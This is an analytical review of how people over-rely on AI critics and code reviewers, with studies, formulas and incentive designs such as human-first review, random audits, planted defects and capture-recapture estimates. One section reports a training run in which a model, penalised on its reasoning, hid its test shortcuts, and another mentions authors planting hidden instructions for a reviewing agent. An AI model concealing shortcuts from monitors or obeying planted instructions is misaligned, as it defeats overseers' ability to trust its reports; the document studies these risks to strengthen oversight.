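By a later round, unaided raters had improved with practice from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole collection. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence score made raters do worse than working alone. This fits the spelling-checker and mammography studies, where the aids did more harm to more capable people. A company that tests a critic with new raters might later find that it no longer helps them.

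### When people have little to lose

Seeing an AI's answers does not always make people less accurate where the AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions and focused on those where GPT-5-mini was least confident. On 122 of these, raters who saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided raters and 37.7% for the model.

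Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but the figures are weak evidence of it, because over-reliance should have made people less accurate where the model was wrong. The benefit came mainly from people adopting the model's correct suggestions, and they did not become clearly better at catching its errors.

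The contrast with Shi and colleagues may arise because Xu and colleagues' raters were initially wrong on most of these questions, so they had few correct answers to give up. The second suggestion was also sometimes correct, though people tended to settle on the first and discount the second. Shi and colleagues randomized the order of the suggestions to avoid this, but their raters still seldom chose the right alternative.

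Xu and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the method that divides a question into smaller ones. It raised accuracy on questions about long texts, where a rater can look up each part separately, but not on any of three tests of detecting deception. In one kind of failure, the conversation was about gardening, and the model produced smaller questions about gardening. The rater had to decide whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, but none of the smaller questions covered this, so the way the model divided the task left any suspicious behavior unchecked. Shi and colleagues later asked the model to explain how each smaller question related to the overall aim.

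### When the gains outweigh the over-reliance

An AI assistant can still be useful when people over-rely on it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for courts that handle unpaid debts. If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the company claiming the debt without a trial. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each such case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

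The researchers then trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommended a verdict and quoted supporting passages from the files. Students could open the original page to check. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

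Students accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences were small and could be due to chance.

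The study tells us much less about missed defects than about overall accuracy. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of errors in each group's 1,428 decisions:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a valid requirement | 143 | 76 |
| Missed a defect | 22 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. Six of the eight extra defects that aided students caught concerned a single requirement, that a company not ask for more money in its final request than in its original complaint. Students with and without the assistant caught nearly the same number of defects on the other requirements. A defendant who faces wage deductions because of a missed defect has more at stake than a company that must resubmit its papers, so a court would want a larger study of missed defects before relying on the assistant.

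The assistant's high accuracy helps to explain why this result looks better than Shi and colleagues'. It was right on between 87% and 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. If an AI is right on a share *a* of questions, then the effect of its help on human accuracy is

$$\text{change} = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where Δ<sub>right</sub> is the change on questions it gets right and Δ<sub>wrong</sub> the change on those it gets wrong. With Shi and colleagues' list of answers, people gained 7.3 points on the first kind and lost 16.1 on the second. At Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3%, this comes to a loss of 0.8 points. The break-even point is 69%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would gain about 5 points, close to the improvement in the court study.

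The same degree of deference to an AI can produce good or poor results on average, and good average results don't mean that people are catching the AI's mistakes. Whether that matters depends on the team's purpose. A court with four minutes per case may reasonably accept some over-reliance in return for fewer errors overall. But a company that pays people specifically to find what its AI misses would lose much of the value of their work if they relied on the AI too much.

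The court task also suited this kind of help because the files averaged 55 pages and much of the work was finding a date, an address or an amount. Checking a quoted line takes far less time than searching for it. But a rater judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous may have no such line to check.

### A parallel in machine training

AI systems can also remove the signs that a check detects without correcting the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that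 the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the check did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The result resembles a programmer suppressing a correct warning, though this was one small run that Google did not use for any released model, and training changes a model differently from how incentives change a person.

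### How a blind spot could pass to the next critic

Developers train critics on people's judgements, so a critic that influences those judgements could affect its own successors. Suppose a critic never comments on programs that use the wrong database. Raters who trust it give such programs high marks. If the company trains its next critic on those marks, the new critic learns that the programs are fine. Some links in this chain have better support than others:

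| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The critic misses some kinds of defect | Demonstrated in many tests |
| Raters catch fewer AI mistakes after seeing its verdict | Demonstrated for some kinds of help by Jain and colleagues; suggested by Shi and colleagues |
| Raters choose labels to agree with a critic that scores them | Inferred from incentives and from studies of other tasks |
| Developers train critics on people's judgements | Demonstrated by CriticGPT |
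| The new critic misses the same defects because of those labels | Inferred |

The last step is plausible because a critic learns from what its raters reward. To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors rate critiques, trained a reward model on the ratings, and trained the critic to score well on that model. If raters can't tell that a critique has left something out, they can't reward a more complete one. The same process could preserve false alarms, since raters may score a convincing description of a nonexistent bug highly.

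McAleese and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that critics may introduce consistent new biases into people's labels, which could make the trained model worse. They did not test this because training separate models on labels from people with and without critics was too expensive. The connection between critics and training data is more than hypothetical, since OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to bring critics like CriticGPT into its process for collecting labels.

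Even if every step holds, the blind spot need not be permanent. Let *m* be the share of some kind of defect that the critic misses, and *q* the raters' conditional catch rate for that kind. If the next critic learns to find every defect that the labels identify, it will miss

$$m_{\text{next}} = m(1-q)$$

Suppose a critic starts out missing every defect of this kind, and in each generation raters catch the same share, *q*, of the defects it misses. If *q* is 36.7%, the critic still misses 25% of them after three generations. If *q* is 20.6%, it still misses 50%. (These are the rates at which Shi and colleagues' raters answered correctly where Sonnet was wrong, used here as an illustration.) Over-reliance on the critic would thus slow the correction of a blind spot. If raters only ever aimed for the critic's agreement, *q* would be zero and the critic would never improve on these defects.

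Real progress would probably be slower than the formula implies, because new critics don't learn perfectly from their labels and the defects that remain after each round are likely to be harder for people to find too.

CriticGPT's training avoided part of the problem. The contractors knew where they had planted bugs, so they could check whether a critique had found them without relying on a critic. OpenAI also updated the critic that contractors had to fool, which directed them towards bugs that a recent version could miss. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the planted bugs, those critics were much worse at finding bugs, whether planted or not. But contractors can plant only the kinds of bug they think of, and a mistake that neither they nor the critic would recognise could still pass from one generation of critics to the next.

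## Ways to keep authors working on the task

A critic's blind spots last longer when people stop finding the defects it misses. A team can try to prevent this by keeping human reviewers from deferring to the critic, or by giving authors a reason to look for defects it doesn't check for. Researchers have tested some ways to reduce reviewers' deference, but very few ways to give authors that reason.

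### Human first, critic second

A colleague who reviews a change before seeing the critic's comments can't take a lack of comments as a sign that the change is good. They have to record their own review first, because otherwise they could easily skim the code and agree with the comments.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw an AI system's answers from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first and could then revise them. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, their accuracy was:

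| | AI answers from the start | AI answers second |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, although these accuracy differences are small for a study of this size. Both groups took about three minutes per image. Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. A team that has people answer before they see the critic's findings may therefore dismiss some of the correct ones. This could happen less often in programming, where a reviewer can often run the code to check whether a comment is right.

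In a randomised trial, 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases, seeing an AI's analysis either before or after doing their own (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Neither order had an overall advantage. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% on their own and 82% after revising, and the 3-point gap between the groups could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, so deferring to it did little harm to their scores. Working alone first should help more when the person knows something the critic doesn't, as with the plan to retire the old database.

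The human's answers can also influence the critic. In the group where the AI went second, it had access to the doctor's answers, and its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. A critic that goes second should therefore review the work without access to the human's comments.

Human-first review also takes sustained attention. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes one person who checked 60 AI-generated video ads without seeing an AI's findings. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the AI's findings on screen, the same reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. The reviewer may have made some of those extra marks out of deference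 to the AI, and the data come from only one person, but the decline suggests that human-first review works best in short sessions.

Authors can use the critic before a human reviews their work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written patches, because they felt obliged to check them. The delay disappeared when the company showed the patches to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. A company could do the same with all of a critic's comments. The colleague in the invoice story would still have received a tidy change, but without a clean AI review beside it. None of these studies measured whether the order of review affects how authors divide their effort.

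### Advice without a score or gate

Authors have less to gain from pleasing a critic that gives no score and can't block their work. Numerical targets can distort human reviewers' work too. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) warns that if a company expects a minimum number of defects per document, inspectors may be tempted to find that many whatever the document's quality.

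The ICLR referees often acted on optional advice, but developers on GitHub ignored most comments from many AI reviewers, including valid comments. Google's policy is a reasonable compromise. It blocks code only for faults that are certain and easy to fix, and leaves everything else as advice.

The multitask model predicts that authors will do the rest of the task better if the critic advises them instead of acting as a gate their work must pass. No published experiment appears to have tested this by comparing the same critic in both roles and counting the defects it misses. Managers can undo the change by counting unresolved comments in performance reviews, which turns the advice back into a score.

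### Limits on resubmission

Limiting the number of attempts makes it harder to get a bad draft through by resubmitting it unchanged. If a critic passes the draft 20% of the time, its author has a 36% chance of getting it through in two attempts and a 67% chance in five. But the limit also hurts authors who fix a real defect in each round, as do penalties for extra submissions, which teachers have tried with autograders.

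A narrower rule would keep every finding open until somebody repairs the fault or explains why the finding is wrong, even if later runs don't mention it. This would prevent authors from clearing a warning by rerunning the review on unchanged work. Snyk (2026), a security company that sells a competing tool, repeatedly scanned the same code with language models. Of 161 findings that were not on the reference list from Snyk's own scanner, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 appeared in all five. Some of those findings were probably false alarms, but an author could still often have made a warning disappear by running the scan again.

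The system should probably store that history without showing the critic its earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave AI judges a random failing score and told them it came from an earlier round. The paper concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence, which would be unfair to an author who had since improved the work.

Authors can get around any limit on submissions by trying their work on their own copy of the model first. No one appears to have tested such limits with AI code reviewers.

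### Random expert audits

An expert who examines a random sample of finished work can find defects that the critic doesn't check for. For audits to deter neglect, the expected loss from an audit must exceed what the author gains by neglecting those defects. Careful authors leave some defects too, so only the extra risk from neglect counts:

$$a\,(d_n - d_c)\,L > G$$

Here *a* is the share of changes that experts audit, *d*<sub>n</sub> is the chance that an audit finds a defect in neglected work, *d*<sub>c</sub> is the same chance for careful work, *L* is the author's loss when an audit finds a defect, and *G* is the gain from neglect.

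Suppose neglecting the task saves an author three hours per change. Experts audit 10% of changes and find defects in 50% of the neglected changes they audit and 20% of the careful ones. To deter neglect, the penalty for a detected defect must be worth more than 3 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 100 hours. With a 100-hour penalty, a careful author would lose an average of two hours per change to ordinary mistakes.

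Judging a longer record is fairer. If experts audit 20 of an author's changes over a year, they will find defects in about ten from an author who neglects this work and about four from a careful one. A careful author would have ten or more defective changes by bad luck less than 1% of the time.

Audits can also estimate how common unchecked defects are, which the critic's records can't. If experts find them in 10 of 50 randomly chosen changes, the rate among all changes is probably between 11% and 33%, or higher if the experts missed some. The audit that found defects in 4% of approved court judgments was useful in this way even though it led to no punishment.

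The main drawback is the expert time required, about 100 hours for every 1,000 changes in this example if an audit takes an hour. Authors could adapt by learning what particular experts dislike, or by splitting a risky change into pieces so that no auditor sees the whole. Experts can make this harder by choosing which changes to audit only after the authors have finished, and by tracing how each one fits into the wider system. Nobody appears to have tested whether such audits would change how people work with an AI critic.

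### Planted defects

A team can also plant known defects in a piece of work and count how many its reviewers find. If the defects are of kinds that the critic misses, the count directly measures how often reviewers catch what the critic does not. The team could also reward authors for finding planted defects in the code they build on, so that looking for defects the critic doesn't check for would sometimes earn credit, though this idea is untested.

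Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones remain, a method that Briand and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer has found three quarters of the real defects too, so the program began with 40 and ten remain. But planted defects are often much easier to find. If the reviewer catches real defects only half as often as planted ones, the program began with 80 and 50 remain.

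Small tests of AI reviewers can also mislead. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI review systems by running each one three times on each of eight cases with planted defects. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But runs on the same case tended to agree, and the figure rose to about 6% when Kwon analyzed the results by case instead of by run. Two systems with identical opening instructions also found 15 and 20 defects in their first pass, so chance alone could produce a sizeable difference. Kwon concludes that the test needed 12 to 25 cases and that more runs of the same eight would not have helped.

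Somebody has to remove every planted defect before release. Planting many in one file can also distort the measurement. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one and 39% in files that contained nine. Newer models may do better, but a few defects spread over many files are a safer test. People could still learn to recognise planted defects and look for those instead of real ones.

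### Rewards tied to later outcomes

Failures in use can expose any kind of defect, so authors who bear some of the consequences have a reason to look beyond the critic's list. A company could count the outages and customer complaints it traces to a change, or the times colleagues have to undo it.

Serious failures are rare, so an individual's record depends heavily on luck. Suppose 1% of careful changes and 3% of careless ones cause a serious failure. After 50 changes, a careful author has a 39% chance of having caused at least one, while a careless author has a 22% chance of having caused none. Combining a team's records reduces the effect of luck but gives each member less reason to take care. Responsibility can also be unclear. The programmer who wrote the invoice page, the colleague who approved it and the manager who never mentioned the plan to retire the old database all contributed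 to the fault.

Authors can improve these numbers without improving the software. They can patch a bad change repeatedly to avoid a revert, describe a bug fix as a new feature, or refuse risky work that the company needs. Direct evidence about the rewards is lacking. Even for ordinary code review, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) notes that earlier studies counted the defects reviewers found without following the long-term effect.

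### Estimating the defects that remain

Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, can estimate how many defects both the critic and the human reviewer missed. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If the second group includes half of the marked animals, it probably contains about half of the whole population.

Suppose a critic finds 40 defects, a human finds 30, and 20 are common to both lists. The human found half of the critic's defects, so the 30 are probably about half of the total:

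$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the two counts and *m* is the overlap. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, which leaves an estimated ten.

Now suppose the program really has 60 defects, but the human reads the critic's comments first and spends the review confirming them. The human still reports 30, and 28 of them are on the critic's list:

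| | Separate reviews | Human follows the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Defects on both lists | 20 | 28 |
| Defects found | 50 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 60 | About 43 |
| Estimated to remain | 10 | About 1 |
| Really remaining | 10 | 18 |

The program looks nearly free of defects because the human found fewer of them. If a manager rewarded reviewers for a low estimate of remaining defects, copying the critic would be the easiest way to earn the reward.

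Shared difficulty biases the estimate in the same direction even when the two reviews are separate. With average catch rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the estimate comes to roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + \operatorname{cov}}$$

where *N* is the true number and cov is the covariance from the formula for two separate checks. If both tend to find the same easy defects, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Defects that neither could ever find don't affect the estimate at all. If the program also had ten faults like the one in the invoice page, and neither the critic nor the human knew about the old database, the estimate would stay at 60.

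Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. One critic and one human make only two.

More recent evidence comes from a different problem, counting AI agents' unlogged actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, deliberately interrupted a test system's logging and compared the estimates with the true count. When the estimates used activity logs and a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only two activity logs that lost records in the same interruptions, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs. The final state helped because it recorded actions differently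 and so missed different ones. In other tests with simulated losses, the method failed without any sign in its output.

Theodoro also found that the estimates went wrong when records from different logs were hard to match. In code review, somebody has to decide whether two comments describe the same defect. If the comments in two of the 20 apparent matches described different defects, the right estimate would be about 67.

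To use the method, a team should have the human and the critic separately review the same unrevised version, and count only confirmed defects. Adding more people doesn't help much if they all start by reading the critic's comments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people who had read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

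*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) instead uses reports from users to estimate the chance that the next bug they encounter will be previously unknown. It divides the number of bugs that users have encountered exactly once by the total number of times they have encountered any bug. If 6 bugs have turned up only once in 100 encounters, the chance is about 6%. In simulations, the average estimate was never too low. The method works only for bugs that users notice and report, which might exclude one that leaves a former customer's account open.

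### A second, different critic

Having to satisfy two critics with different weaknesses gives an author more reason to understand the program, if understanding it is quicker than satisfying each critic separately. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested how much a second model helps with the code itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

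| Writer and reviewer | Solutions that passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

Review by a different model improved Codex's solutions and made Claude's worse. Claude fixed more of Codex's solutions than Codex did, but Claude was also the better programmer, so the result doesn't show that using a different model as the reviewer helps in itself. Claude working alone did at least as well as any pair.

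Xiang and colleagues don't report how many errors the models shared, but their figures imply that seven problems had a wrong final answer both when Claude reviewed Codex and when Codex reviewed Claude. If the two pairings had failed independently, about two problems would have had wrong answers in both. Some problems may have been hard for any model, but either way a second model offers less protection than two independent checks would.

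Much of the harm came from letting the reviewer rewrite working programs. In Kwon's test, the second pass added comments to those from the first, and in 48 paired runs it never lost a planted defect that the first pass had found. A second critic that only comments still takes up the author's time. If two critics each raise false alarms on 10% of correct changes, independently of each other, 19% of correct changes will get at least one false alarm.

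### Updating the critic with escaped defects

When a defect gets past the critic, a team can update the critic to check for similar ones. After the invoice failure, the company could add a rule against new code that checks logins in the old database. The critic would then warn the next programmer who made that mistake, so the most direct way to pass the critic would also protect the customer.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents. The developers turned corrections they kept having to repeat into reusable instructions. The study doesn't measure whether this prevents defects.

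Each new rule can raise false alarms and give authors another check to pass, so a team can first test it on past changes that turned out to be sound. The team also has to check what a rule's fixes achieve. If a rule forbids calling a function that uses an old database, an author in a hurry might call another function that uses the same database. The team should delete rules that no longer apply, such as this one once the old database is gone. Above all, it needs a way to find missed defects that doesn't depend on the critic, such as audits, customer reports or people who review changes before the critic does.

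### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes that people no longer be required to review most code. AI agents would review routine changes, and people would step in when an agent was uncertain or the risk was high.

According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and authors may wait a day or more for a reply. Human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom find deep logical faults. An agent can read the whole program and its history, run the tests and fix what it finds, at any hour. Coding agents now solve more than 80% of the tasks in a well-known benchmark of real software problems, up from under 2% a few years ago. As agents write more code, a company that insists on human approval will get either a long queue or approvals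 from people who haven't really looked. Monperrus thinks those approvals only make it look as if the code has been checked.

Some of the evidence on over-reliance suggests that a company loses little by dropping a human review that consists of reading an AI's comments and agreeing. Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported few of the planted issues it had missed, and contractors working with CriticGPT found no more serious problems than CriticGPT alone. The same evidence is also a reason to have the human review the work before reading the AI's comments.

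Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may miss the kinds of fault that a similar model tends to write, and suggests requiring several agents to agree. Both pairings of Claude and Codex failed to solve the same seven problems, which suggests that requiring agreement would protect less than it seems to. An author could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, as some researchers have done in papers, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

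Current models also miss many faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Even at the highest effort tested, the best model accepted 45% of the wrong ones. About 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail stricter ones. If that model reviewed such patches and raised false alarms at the study's average rate, about 9% of those it accepted would still be wrong. These results may understate the models' ability, because 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed tests that may require more than the original request did. The study also didn't test human reviewers, who might have done worse.

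Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk and regulated code, major design decisions, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The invoice page belongs in the last category, but nobody involved knew that. An agent that has no information about the plan to retire the old database has no reason to report uncertainty, while a colleague who has heard about the plan might notice the problem without looking for it. The proposal is therefore much safer if a company writes such plans down where its agents can read them.

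Human review also has purposes besides finding defects. Agarwal and colleagues list governance, spreading knowledge, training newcomers and keeping team members aware of one another's work. Monperrus argues that agents can write better explanations than a busy colleague, but accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need substitutes such as pair programming.

Human review is worthwhile if people catch enough extra harm to justify their time. If a review takes half an hour and one change in 100 contains a defect that only the human would catch, review is worthwhile when such a defect would do more harm than losing 50 hours of work. Existing studies don't provide the actual rate of such defects, which will vary between companies and fall as agents improve.

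To measure how much authors shape their work to pass AI review, a company could randomly assign routine changes to review by AI agents alone, by agents and then a person, or by a person who records a review before seeing the agents' comments. It would then track the harm from defects that surface later, separating the kinds the agents check for from the kinds they don't. To detect a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of changes with serious defects, it would need about 2,300 changes in each group, which is feasible for a company that reviews tens of thousands a month.

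That trial would show what reviewers catch, but not how authors respond, because authors wouldn't know which kind of review to expect. To learn whether authors neglect unchecked defects when no person will read their work, the company would have to assign each team to one kind of review for months and tell the team which kind it was. After a year, it could ask members of each team to diagnose a failure in code that a colleague had changed, to see whether the teams without human review still understood their own software.
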